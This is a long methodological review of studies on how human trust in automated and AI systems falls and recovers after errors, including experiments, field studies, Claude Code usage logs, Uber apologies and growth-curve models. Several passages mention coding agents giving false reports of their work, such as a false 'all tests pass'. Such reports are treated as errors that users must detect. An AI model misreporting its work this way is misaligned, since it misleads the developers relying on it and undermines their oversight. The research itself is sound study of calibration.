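People who stop consulting a machine can't find out that it has improved. A study of trust recovery should therefore record how many good outputs each participant saw, or require all participants to look at each output before deciding whether to use it.

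### One malfunction in seven days

Whereas a bad session in Tolmeijer and colleagues' experiment was bad throughout, an experiment run from Vienna in the summer of 2021 placed a single error in seven working days of otherwise good performance. Each day, 171 people studied a text about new technology and took a five-question quiz. An assistant called PLANT recommended which passages to study. Participants believed that software produced the recommendations, but the researchers had written them. Participants were paid €35 for completing the study and €0.50 for each correct answer.

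On the fourth day, two of the four groups received a faulty recommendation. One of these groups then got a notice that a language-processing model had malfunctioned and that the problem was solved, while the other got no explanation. PLANT never failed for the remaining two groups, one of which had access to a general description of how it worked. After each quiz, participants rated their trust from 0 to 100.

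| Group | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction, with explanation | 83.9 | 73.4 | 84.8 |
| Malfunction, no explanation | 84.7 | 75.8 | 79.7 |
| No malfunction, with description | 89.5 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| No malfunction, no description | 86.6 | 85.2 | 85.7 |

Trust barely changed in the groups without a malfunction, so the error almost certainly caused the fall on day 4. By the next day, the group given an explanation had regained all the trust it lost, while the group without one had regained 44%.

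The researchers nevertheless concluded that their hypothesis about explanations was not supported, because trust on day 5 did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.19). But they had predicted that trust would increase more after an explanation, not that it would end up higher. The relevant comparison is the change from day 4 to day 5, which did differ significantly between the groups (p < 0.05). The results therefore favour the explanation more than their conclusion suggests.

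The running success rate is 0.80 after three good days, falls to 0.67 after a bad day, and rises to 0.71 after another good one, regaining 36% of the loss. The group without an explanation regained about the same share of its lost trust, so its recovery can be explained without forgiveness. The group with an explanation recovered much more than PLANT's record alone would justify. That would be reasonable if the fault had been fixed, since an old failure is weak evidence of how a repaired machine will perform.

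It isn't clear which part of the notice helped, because it combined a reason for the failure with an assurance that the failure was over. It was much like the update notice that worked best in Pareek and colleagues' experiment. The group that received the notice had also been able to read the general description of PLANT since the first day, and had initially lost slightly more trust. A better comparison would give one group the reason, another the assurance and a third both.

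The experiment also cannot show how trust changed overnight. Participants gave their day 5 rating after PLANT had worked properly again, so the recovery combines the effects of the notice, a night's delay and a correct recommendation. A rating at the start of day 5, before the new recommendation, would have separated the effect of that recommendation from the other two.

To isolate the effect of the delay, researchers could stage the same error for everyone and vary how long people wait before the next output. One group might continue after five minutes and another after two days, and both would rate their trust just before continuing. Randomly giving half of each group an explanation of the error would also show whether the explanation's effect lasts through the wait. Both groups should then see the same number of further outputs.

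The stakes were low. Someone who got every question wrong on the day of the malfunction lost €2.50, and some participants said in interviews that the error had not bothered them much. The researchers reported ratings of trust but not whether people kept following the recommendations, so someone who rated PLANT at 85 on day 5 may have gone back to reading the full text. The trust questionnaire included items such as the percentage of the time that PLANT performed as instructed, so it measured perceived reliability as much as willingness to depend on the system.

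The researchers had first tried one session a week for seven weeks, but they shortened the study after most pilot participants dropped out. Daily sessions kept more people in the study but left them little time between sessions to forget the error or hear about it from others.

### Ten days with a coding assistant

A longer study can also let errors arise naturally from the work. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 computer-science students in California who were learning to use the AI programming assistant GitHub Copilot. About half had never used it before.

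The students completed a six-item trust survey at the start of an 80-minute lecture and again at the end, about an hour later. In between, the instructor explained how language models work, demonstrated Copilot's features and some of its mistakes, and gave the class a 13-minute task. The students then used Copilot in a ten-day project to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines, and completed the survey a third time.

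Each time after the first, the researchers also asked whether trust had changed since the start of the lecture or the project.

| Reported change in trust | During the lecture | During the project |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 49.3% | 39.4% |
| No change | 33.8% | 23.9% |
| Decreased | 16.9% | 36.6% |

The share of students reporting a fall in trust more than doubled between the lecture and the project, although slightly more students still reported a rise than a fall. Among students whose trust had risen during the lecture, 49% reported another rise during the project and 40% reported a fall, a split that an average would hide.

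Average trust rose over the three surveys, but almost half of the total increase came from one of the six items. Students' agreement that they understood Copilot well enough to predict its behaviour rose from 2.59 to 3.83 on a five-point scale. Their agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose only from 2.96 to 3.15, and neither change between consecutive surveys was significant. Students could become more confident that they can predict Copilot without trusting it more, because a developer can predict that an assistant will fail at a task.

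The students' comments suggest that errors lowered their trust. Of the 26 whose trust fell during the project, 54% mentioned incorrect code and 31% mentioned that Copilot couldn't find the right part of the program. But students encountered different errors at different times, and the surveys don't show how trust changed after any particular one. If students had given a one-line trust rating after each working session and noted any errors they found, the study could have tracked these changes.

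The study has no control group, so it can't show that using Copilot caused the changes. During those ten days, the students also gained experience with the program they were editing, and may have used other AI tools or talked to classmates. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the instructor's apparent endorsement may have raised trust, and that repeated questions about trust may have changed how students thought about it.

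The project was also harder than the lecture, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of time from that of difficulty. A fall in trust after ten days might have appeared within an hour if the lecture had included a task as hard as the project.

The researchers did not record how often Copilot was right for each student or which suggestions the student accepted, so it is impossible to tell whether the students' judgement improved. More than a third of all students wrote that Copilot needed a competent programmer to complete parts of the task, which sounds like better calibration. But a student whose trust fell may have learned Copilot's limits or may have become too suspicious after one bad experience.

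An instructor could address both problems without denying anyone the tool. Half the class, chosen at random, would use Copilot for the first of two projects, and the other half would use it for the second. Everyone would complete the surveys at the same times. During the first project, the students without Copilot would show how trust changes through coursework and repeated surveys alone. A log of accepted suggestions and a set of tests hidden from students would show whether the students got better at telling correct code from incorrect code.

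### Whether goodwill builds up

An error may damage trust less when it follows weeks of pleasant and successful work. De Visser and colleagues build their theory of long-term trust around this idea. They call the accumulated goodwill "relationship equity" and compare it to a bank balance that positive acts raise and negative acts lower. Positive acts include good work and social exchanges such as a joke or an admission of weakness. They propose that a large balance may offset a trust violation, while a negative balance makes even a small violation upsetting.

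The idea draws on psychologist John Gottman's research on married couples, which plotted the running total of positive minus negative expressions during a conversation. It remains a hypothesis for people working with machines. De Visser and colleagues present a theory rather than an experiment, and they deliberately leave open how to measure trust.

Their account of relationship equity also allows two measures that give different predictions: the current balance and the area under the curve of the balance over time. Suppose a good session adds 1 and a bad session subtracts 1. After good-bad-bad, the balances are 1, 0 and −1. After bad-bad-good, they are −1, −2 and −1. The final balance is the same, but the sum of the three balances, a rough measure of the area, is 0 for the first sequence and −4 for the second. Only the area measure therefore predicts a lasting advantage for a good start.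 Researchers need to choose between the two measures before they collect data.

People with more evidence that a machine is reliable have good reason to react less to a single error. The running success rate falls from 0.80 to 0.67 when a failure follows three successes, but only from 0.97 to 0.94 when it follows thirty. So if people lost less trust from an error after thirty good sessions than from an error after three, that would not show that goodwill had reduced the loss.

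To test the effect of goodwill, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the machine's record the same. For example, two groups could work with a coding agent for five sessions over two weeks and receive identical code. In one group, the agent would also remember what the person was working on, ask how the last job had turned out and acknowledge their help. Both groups would then see the same false report. If the hypothesis is right, trust should fall less or recover faster in the group with the friendlier agent. Two more groups, one for each version of the agent, would see no false report, which would show how trust changes without an error.

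The researchers would need to measure goodwill before the error, by asking about the relationship rather than reliability. If they inferred goodwill from how well trust survived, the explanation would be circular. They should also measure trust immediately before the error, because participants may already trust the friendlier agent more. And they should allow for the possibility that goodwill makes the loss of trust larger, since a false report from an agent that seemed to care might feel like a betrayal.

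The limited evidence doesn't settle whether goodwill built up over time affects how people react to an error. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* relied heavily on language models from the start, which left little room for goodwill to increase their reliance, but five short conversations can't show how people would react to an error after weeks of use. The PLANT experiment had three good days before its malfunction, but no comparison group with a shorter or less friendly history.

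Goodwill that protects trust could also do harm. *What Are We Measuring?* (2026), a conceptual paper on relationships between people and robots, treats the social bond and trust in the robot's reliability as separate dimensions. It describes high levels of both as ideal for a long relationship, because the relationship can then survive occasional failures. It uses the term "dependence" for a strong bond with low trust, where the person stays attached to a robot they don't consider reliable. A trust questionnaire alone would not detect that attachment.

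The experiment with the friendlier agent should therefore continue for several sessions after the false report, each with both correct and false reports. If people with that agent recover their trust faster but also accept more of the later false reports, goodwill will have protected the relationship but left them more easily misled.

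## Following people who use the machine at work and at home

Even if that experiment with the friendly coding agent ran for several weeks, the researchers would still choose the agent's jobs, plant its false report and pay people to come back. In a field study, users give the machine their own jobs and its errors have consequences for them, but researchers usually can't control who encounters an error or when. A planner whose trust falls after a week of bad forecasts might have lost trust anyway, because the work got harder or a colleague kept complaining.

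To measure the effect of an error, researchers need some evidence of what people would have done without it. Interviews rely on the interviewee's guess. Repeated surveys add earlier measurements and usage logs add records of behaviour, but neither includes a comparison group. A fault that affects only some cases can create one by accident, or researchers can create one by random assignment, as Uber has done with more than a million of its customers.

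### Experts who have used a system for years

*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. The experts clearly saw the system's faults but had come to trust it anyway. Inconsistencies and frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted that trust because they made the system harder to control and understand.

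This seems to clash with Pareek and colleagues' experiment, in which a notice that the model had been updated was the only repair clearly better than silence. But their participants had just watched the AI get eight of ten items wrong, so they had little to lose from an update. An expert has more to lose, because years of use build up knowledge of the system that nobody can gain in a one-hour session. For example, a planner might know that the system allows too little time for unloading at one warehouse, and always add 20 minutes. If the developers fix the fault without telling anyone, those 20 minutes make a good plan worse.

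The experts also overrode decisions they knew to be correct, to protect their colleagues' well-being. The usual measures of reliance would count these overrides as mistakes. Suppose a planner receives 100 correct plans and 20 wrong ones, and accepts 80 of the correct ones and 4 of the wrong ones. Discrimination, the acceptance rate for correct plans minus the rate for wrong ones, is 0.80 − 0.20, or 0.60. If 12 of the rejected correct plans would have met every deadline by giving an exhausted driver another late shift, excluding those 12 raises discrimination to 0.71. Researchers can't make this correction from a log that records only "accepted" or "overridden", so in field studies they should ask for the reason at the time, even if the answer is a single click.

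The evidence consists of the experts' own recollections of their trust and reliance. It doesn't include satisfaction scores or measures of calibration against a known error rate. It also comes from people who stayed. Planners who couldn't stand the system may have moved to other work, so those who remained could report growing trust even if most newcomers lost theirs.

The survivors are probably only part of the explanation. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 dissertation, combines the logistics interviews with four experiments, including one in which people planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks. It concludes that people become more tolerant of a system's errors as they get to know it, and warns that this tolerance is not always appropriate. It also finds that trust and reliance change differently over time, so interviews about trust don't reliably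 show what the experts did with any particular plan.

### Fighter pilots and a system that rarely acts

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to fly into the ground. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed US Air Force pilots in the study's first year about how their opinions of the system had formed and changed. They found that pilots generally trusted it appropriately. Pilots kept a "healthy skepticism", attributed its faults to hardware problems and gave weight to its record of saving lives.

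Pilots can't stop using equipment on their aircraft as easily as most people can delete an app, so survivorship bias is a smaller problem here. But a pilot may fly for years without needing a rescue, and must judge the system largely by what happened to others. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* mentions the favourable press coverage after Auto-GCAS saved its first F-16, in Syria. A rescue like that is more newsworthy than an unnecessary activation. If pilots hear about a larger share of the system's successes than of its failures, they will overestimate it for the same reason as a developer who hears about only a quarter of an agent's errors.

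"Appropriately" is a claim about calibration, which interviews alone can't establish. Researchers would have to ask pilots how often the system activates without cause or fails to activate when it should, then compare the answers with flight records. Maintenance records could test the explanation that faults lie in the hardware. A hardware fault gives pilots little reason to doubt the software's judgement, but if the explanation is wrong, they have dismissed evidence that the software may be unreliable.

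Ho and colleagues also report an unexpected effect on behaviour. A display cue that anticipates an activation could change how pilots fly. For instance, pilots might use the cue to judge how low they can safely go, which would be a form of reliance that a trust questionnaire is unlikely to detect.

### Three surveys of a changing group

Interviewees who look back over years may misremember what they once thought. Repeated surveys avoid this if they reach the same people each time. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and academic staff at a German institute of technology in three waves over about six months. Between the first and third waves, the share of participants who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%, and average perceived reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 on an eight-point scale.

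The waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants. Some people dropped out and others joined, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%, so part of the change may come from who answered. The researchers ran no significance tests. If the first and third waves were separate random samples, the rise in perceived reliability would be about twice its standard error, close to the usual threshold of significance, but the participants were volunteers from one campus. The AI tools also changed during those six months, so participants may have been right to rate them as more reliable.

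In each wave, participants also faced four math problems of increasing difficulty. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest to 81.0%, 66.7% and then 47.8% on the hardest. These percentages appear to represent 20, 17 and 14 correct answers out of 21, and 11 out of 23, so one person's answer moves each figure by four or five points. On the hardest problem, the share of people who believed their solution was correct was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share of correct solutions.

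That gap may overstate what looks like serious overconfidence. The questionnaire asked only people who had used ChatGPT whether they believed the solution was correct, while the researchers scored accuracy from the answers participants submitted. Unless they scored only ChatGPT users' answers, the two figures describe different groups, and the true gap is smaller if ChatGPT users did better on the problem than the others.

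Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the hard part of working with AI is shifting from finding solutions to verifying them. Their evidence on verification is people's own view of whether they could prove an answer right. As a better test, they suggest that future studies give participants AI solutions with deliberate errors and count how many they catch. Repeating this with the same people in every wave would show whether they get better or worse at catching errors. The existing study measured perceived reliability, self-reported use and confidence. It did not measure how often ChatGPT was wrong or track anyone's reaction to a particular error.

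The share of its participants who used AI for "checking of correctness", meaning that they asked AI to check work, rose from 52.4% to 69.6%. This figure doesn't measure how many people checked the AI's own work.

In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) asked 119 software practitioners once about their habits. The practitioners routinely used language models at work, and some consulted them before documentation or colleagues, but said they still verified the output. Participants in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* also said they verified output, but then checked less as the session went on, so self-reports like these need to be compared with records of behaviour.

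### What experienced users let a coding agent do

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before each action by default, but users can turn on full auto-approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

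Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic sees the difference as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

These logs measure reliance directly and on a larger scale than a laboratory can, but they contain no ratings of trust or satisfaction. Anthropic does not break down the agent's error rate by users' experience, so the figures can't show whether experienced users are better calibrated.

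The comparison also can't show how far individual users changed, because people who reached 750 sessions may have been more willing than others from the start to let the agent run. It includes only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so reaching 750 sessions took about five a day. Only a small, keen minority of those who signed up did that.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are two kinds of user, enthusiasts who auto-approve 45% of their sessions and cautious users who auto-approve 15%, and that no user's rate ever changes.

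| | Users with few sessions | Users with 750 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts (45% auto-approved) | 1 in 6 | 5 in 6 |
| Cautious users (15% auto-approved) | 5 in 6 | 1 in 6 |
| Average auto-approval | 20% | 40% |

Average auto-approval doubles because most of the cautious users have quit or use the agent less often. The real figures probably mix this effect with real changes in users' behavior. Anthropic could separate the two by checking the early sessions of people who later reached 750. If those people already auto-approved 40% of their sessions in their first week, experience did not cause the difference.

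If individuals auto-approved more sessions over time, they might be growing complacent or responding reasonably to a better agent. The approval log would look the same either way. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 10% of sessions and users auto-approve 20%. If errors are equally common in auto-approved and other sessions, 2% of all sessions contain an error and run without anyone approving each step. If auto-approval doubles to 40% while the error rate halves to 5%, that figure stays at 2%. If the error rate stays at 10%, it rises to 4%.

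Some of Anthropic's internal data support the explanation that the agent improved. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and a model reading a session's record may accept a false "all tests pass" just as the developer did. The employees also work for the company that makes the agent, so they have knowledge and motives that customers lack.

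Anthropic offers further explanations. Manual approval is the default, so some of the rise may reflect users taking time to change the setting. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more human input and so lead to more interruptions. And a user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing the next one instead of interrupting it. Newcomers may therefore stop the agent as often as experienced users do, but the interruption rate doesn't count those refusals.

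An interruption is also weak evidence that someone caught an error. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Even that category includes both users who spotted a mistake and users who had forgotten to mention something. In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other interruptions came from people who had got enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

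A more precise analysis would compare the share of faulty turns that users interrupt with the share of sound turns that they interrupt. This would measure discrimination in interruptions, but it requires an independent test of the agent's work. The analysis would also have to count false reports, which users can't interrupt because they arrive after the work is over. Manual approval needs the same scrutiny, because a user can press "yes" at every prompt without checking the work.

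A large sample can still include too few sessions per person to follow people over time. A later analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That is an average of 1.7 sessions per person, though users averaged 20 hours a week with the tool during that period. Recording every session of 2,000 people would reveal more about trust after errors than recording one or two sessions from each of 200,000.

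### Forecasts that sales can test

Logs are more informative when the correct answer becomes known without extra effort. A shop can compare its forecast of next week's demand with actual sales a week later, at least if the shelves don't run empty. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, summarise two laboratory experiments and a field study with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer. The retailer was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one, and its planners could adjust forecasts from either model.

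Planners made smaller adjustments as the forecasts improved, as well-calibrated users should. This counts against pure complacency, which would have shrunk the adjustments whether or not the forecasts got better. The planners also lowered forecasts that were too high and raised ones that were too low. This is the only one of these field studies in which people's behaviour can be compared with a changing error rate, because it measured both reliance, as the size of the adjustments, and the machine's actual performance.

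McKinley and colleagues also found that people reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts came from an AI, and they attribute this to higher expectations. The retailer did not switch systems at random, so other changes that came with the new software, such as different training or closer attention from managers, could also explain the field results. The experiments address this by comparing people's reactions to AI and traditional forecasts that performed identically. The planners' stronger reaction is justified if their larger adjustments bring forecasts closer to what customers buy.

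### A screening tool that displayed the wrong scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave workers on its child-welfare hotline a tool to help them decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool uses administrative records to estimate how likely the children are to be placed outside their home or reported again, and displays a risk score from 1 to 20. If the placement score is 18 or higher, the tool flags the case, and a worker who doesn't want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

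The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had displayed wrong scores. Most were close to the right value, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and examined how workers had treated the cases. Their data covered 27,575 records from 11,802 referrals between January 2015 and December 2017, and excluded cases in which workers had no choice.

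The tool influenced decisions. Workers investigated 58% of the cases that deserved a flag before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%. They were less likely to follow the tool when it was wrong, investigating 57% of the cases it had flagged by mistake compared with 66% of all flagged cases.

The difference between correct and mistaken flags must be larger than those nine points, because the 66% includes mistaken flags. The rate for correct flags was probably near 71%, since workers investigated cases that deserved a flag about equally often whatever score they saw. That would put discrimination at about 0.14, much lower than the 0.47 in Tolmeijer and colleagues' house-hunting experiment. But participants in that experiment could check a suggestion against a list of requirements, while hotline workers had to predict a child's future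 and needed a supervisor's approval to overrule a flag.

Workers did better when the score was too low. The table covers cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15.

| | Displayed score too low | Displayed score correct or too high |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | almost 60% | around 30% |
| Accepted for services after investigation | more than half | 15% |

The second row suggests that the workers were right to worry about the underestimated cases, although nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the cases they turned away. Workers showed much less sign of correcting for scores that were too high, except in the highest-risk group.

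De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to other information helped workers correct the tool's errors. Workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which contained the correct entries. Most had also learned to make these decisions without a score. People who join after the tool's arrival won't have that practice and may be worse at correcting its errors.

A worker who reads a long history of earlier reports will be concerned whatever score the tool shows. This is selective reliance, but the worker need not suspect the tool. The researchers believe that workers might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs to its score, which implies that they didn't notice it. The study therefore shows how people used a machine while it was wrong, but not how their trust changed when they found out.

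The study did not measure trust or satisfaction, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that following the score differs from trusting it in this job. A worker may accept that a family is at high long-term risk and still see no need to investigate today's call.

The researchers knew which displayed scores differed from what the tool should have calculated, but even a correctly calculated score can misjudge a child. The recalculation also used later records. If an investigation added information about the adults in a family, it could raise the recalculated score and make the worker who ordered the investigation appear to have spotted an underestimate. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect that such changes affected the scores less than the mistaken zeros did.

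The fault also did not affect families at random. Those with long records presumably had more entries for the queries to lose. Ideally, the researchers would have compared the affected cases with similar ones from before August 2016, when workers did not yet see a score, to measure how much the wrong score changed workers' decisions. They could not do this because they could not reproduce the fault for earlier cases. An organisation that saves the inputs and displayed output of every prediction could make this comparison.

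Researchers could not ethically show wrong scores to randomly chosen hotline workers, so accidents like this one are valuable. They could also provide evidence about trust after an error. If an organisation tells its staff about a fault on a known date, researchers can compare how often staff follow the machine's correct outputs before the announcement, just after it and a few months later. They could also study staff in an office that never used the tool, or whose version never had the fault, to see what else changed in the same period.

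### Apologies to 1.5 million late riders

Uber gives its riders an estimate of how long a trip will take, and riders who arrive late know immediately that the estimate was too short. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 1.5 million US Uber customers who had just had a late trip. The researchers varied whether these customers got an apology by email, how it was worded and whether it included a $5 coupon. Three of the four researchers were working for Uber at the time, under a contract that gave the company no right to review the paper.

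Riders who received no apology for a late trip spent an estimated 5–10% less afterwards than they would have without the delay. This estimate depends on how well the researchers chose the riders they compared, because late trips were not randomly assigned. The estimated effects of the apologies are more reliable because the researchers assigned those at random.

An apology with a coupon increased later spending, and the benefit was still detectable after three months, even after subtracting the coupon's cost. A coupon sent at a random time had less effect than one sent right after a late trip, so the money alone doesn't explain the result. An apology without a coupon had little effect and sometimes did harm, and any benefit faded quickly.

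The weak result for words is more informative here than it would be in a laboratory study because the experiment was so large. If the riders had been divided equally into ten groups, each group would have had 150,000 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.01 standard deviations. With groups of 80, as in Esterwood and Robert's warehouse experiment, the smallest difference researchers can reliably detect is about 45 times as large. The rider experiment also gives some support to Pak and Rovira's prediction that an apology has a short-lived effect, though over months rather than minutes.

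Halperin and colleagues explain the results with a model in which a customer is unsure whether a company is good or bad at its job, and treats an apology as evidence. In a simplified form, the odds that the company is good change as follows:

$$\text{odds after the apology} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{apology} \mid \text{good company})}{P(\text{apology} \mid \text{bad company})}$$

If an apology costs nothing, good and bad companies apologise equally often, so it doesn't change the customer's opinion of the company. A coupon costs money, and a good company will pay for one more readily because it has more to gain from keeping the customer. Suppose good companies offer coupons twice as often as bad ones. After receiving one, a customer who thought there was a 50% chance that the company was good would put it at 67%, while a customer who was already 95% sure would move only to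 97%. The model predicts that apologies work best on newer customers, and the experiment found that they did.

The weaker effect among regular riders may reflect who stays with Uber rather than what riders learn about the company. Regular riders kept using it through earlier late trips, while riders who take lateness badly may have left. Randomly assigning apologies doesn't make regular riders comparable with new ones.

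The model does less well with severity. Apologies helped more after slightly late and extremely late trips than after those in between. According to the paper, the model predicts this, because an extreme delay probably comes from traffic or weather and so reveals little about the company. But the model assumes that delays follow a bell curve for both kinds of company, with the same spread and a longer average delay for the bad one. Under those assumptions, a longer delay always makes it more likely that the company is bad, so an extreme delay should leave the customer with very little doubt. The observed pattern would fit a different model, in which rare events such as road closures cause most of the extreme delays for both kinds of company.

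The researchers sent further apologies to some of the customers who had a second or third late trip. After several late trips, repeated apologies did worse than fewer apologies, especially when they included a promise of better service. Halperin and colleagues conclude that customers hold the company to a higher standard after an apology, and that the next late trip then breaks a promise.

Uber's riders experienced errors on separate trips over a period of months, and repeated apologies still backfired, so errors coming too close together can't explain their reaction. A broken promise explains it better, and may also explain how people reacted to the robot that brought the wrong box three times in ten.

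Repeats of this experiment should randomise riders again at each error. The first apology can change how often people ride, and people who ride more are more likely to have another late trip. Riders who have a second late trip after an apology may therefore differ from those who have one after no apology. Randomly assigning the second message among people who had the same first message removes that difference.

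The experiment measured spending, which is closest to reliance on the service as a whole, rather than ratings of trust or satisfaction. Uber knew how many minutes off each estimate was, but the researchers did not compare these errors with how accurate riders believed the estimates to be, so they could not assess calibration. An email with a coupon doesn't make the next estimate more accurate. A rider who has learned to allow an extra ten minutes for every trip may spend as much as before, and the change would show only in when that rider books a car to the airport.

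## Analysing change over time when users leave and systems are updated

Any benefit from Uber's apologies faded quickly unless the apology included a coupon. A single measurement soon after the message might not have shown that difference. Researchers can tell short-lived repairs from lasting ones by fitting a curve to repeated measurements. They must also check that the curve reflects changes in trust rather than changes in which users still respond or which version of the system those users have.

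### Three repairs with the same early result

A simple model of recovery has trust rise quickly after an error and then level off:

$$T(t) = T_{\text{final}} - (T_{\text{final}} - T_0)\,e^{-kt}$$

Here *T*₀ is trust just after both the error and the machine's response to it, *T*_final is the level that trust approaches, and *k* is the speed of recovery. At *k* = 0.5 per session, each session closes 39% of the remaining gap between trust and *T*_final. Lee and Moray's equation gives the same curve if the machine works steadily after its error and 61% of the gap carries over from one session to the next.

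Some evidence supports this shape. Yang and colleagues list stabilisation as a property of trust, by which they mean that an average person's trust settles over repeated use of the same automation. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), participants rated their trust at each intersection of a drive. Trust rose again when the automation worked reliably after its errors, but more slowly than it had at first. An analyst should therefore estimate *k* separately for the periods before and after the error. Some participants' trust stayed low throughout, even after a reliable stretch, so a single curve won't describe everyone.

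Suppose trust is 3.5 on a seven-point scale after an error and recovers towards 5.5 if the machine says nothing. An apology raises the starting level by 0.6 points, to 4.1, but doesn't change the final level. Its advantage over silence after *t* sessions is 0.6*e*^(−0.5*t*), which is 0.05 points after five sessions. A second repair, such as attaching the full test log to every report, has no immediate effect but raises the final level by 0.92 points. A third only speeds up recovery, increasing the rate *k* from 0.5 to 0.85.

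| Advantage over silence, in points | Just after the error | 1 session later | 2 sessions | 5 sessions | 10 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises trust just after the error | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Raises the final level | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Speeds up recovery | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

A researcher who measured trust only after one session would find the same advantage for all three repairs. One who measured it only immediately after the error would conclude that the apology worked and the others did not. Even at five sessions, few studies could distinguish the first repair from the third, because 0.05 and 0.14 points are so close.

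*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* reports trust ratings of 61.8 straight after the apology in its information-gathering task and 61.0 after a short period of reflection. The two ratings were too close together in time to show where trust would have settled after more work with the robot.

Timmons and Preacher (2015), in *The Importance of Temporal Design*, simulated data from 50 people with 6 to 21 measurements each and varied the timing of those measurements. For power, exponential and S-shaped curves, concentrating measurements around the sharpest bend generally gave the best estimates. A trust recovery curve bends most right after the error, so researchers should measure often then and less often later. They still need at least one late measurement, because early ratings contain little information about the final level of trust.

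Long gaps between measurements can also change the apparent shape of a recovery. Timmons and Preacher describe a study that recorded infants' motor skills daily. In the daily records, 15.7% of the skills seemed to appear abruptly, while most came and went before settling. When the researchers kept only one record a month, 92.7% seemed to appear abruptly. Similarly, a weekly trust survey could make a recovery that wavered for five days look immediate.

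### A starting point, a slope and a response for each person

A mixed-effects growth model estimates the average course of trust and how far each person departs from it. In a study with one error, each person has a starting point, a slope before the error, a drop at the error and a change of slope afterwards:

$$\text{trust} = (a + a_i) + (b + b_i)\,\text{time} + (c + c_i)\,\text{error} + (d + d_i)\,\text{since} + \text{noise}$$

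The plain letters are averages, and the letters with an *i* show how far person *i* differs from those averages. The model is called "mixed" because it contains both. The table shows the coding for seven sessions with an error in the fourth, and the average trust if *a* = 5.0, *b* = 0.1, *c* = −1.5 and *d* = 0.3.

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
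| Error has happened | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sessions since the error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average trust | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

A person whose *c*ᵢ is −1 loses 2.5 points instead of 1.5. To test an apology, the researcher compares *c* and *d* between people who received it and people who did not. A difference in *c* means the apology reduced the initial loss of trust, and a difference in *d* means trust then recovered at a different rate.

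*Understanding Relative and Absolute Change in Discontinuous Growth Models* explains how the coding affects what a test means. In the table, trust rises by 0.4 points per session after the error, but *d* is 0.3 because it measures the change from the earlier slope. If the analyst stops the "time" count at the error, the same data give a *d* of 0.4. A significant *d* then means that trust rose after the error, whereas with the first coding it means that trust rose faster than before.

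In *Trust after violations*, Fulmer and Gelfand (2015) used a model of this kind for trust between people. In each of 19 rounds, 72 students received 100 coins and decided how many to send to a partner, who was really a computer program. The game tripled the coins, and the partner returned about half of them, except in rounds 5 to 7, when it kept at least 70%. The model had separate terms for the drop in trust, the speed of the fall, the rebound and the speed of the rebound.

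The separate terms showed that, among students with collectivist values and strong ties to their university, a severe violation by a supposed fellow student reduced trust more and faster than a mild one. Trust also recovered less after the severe violation, at the weaker threshold of p < 0.10, but the speed of recovery did not differ. These results are tentative because each of the four experimental groups had only 18 students.

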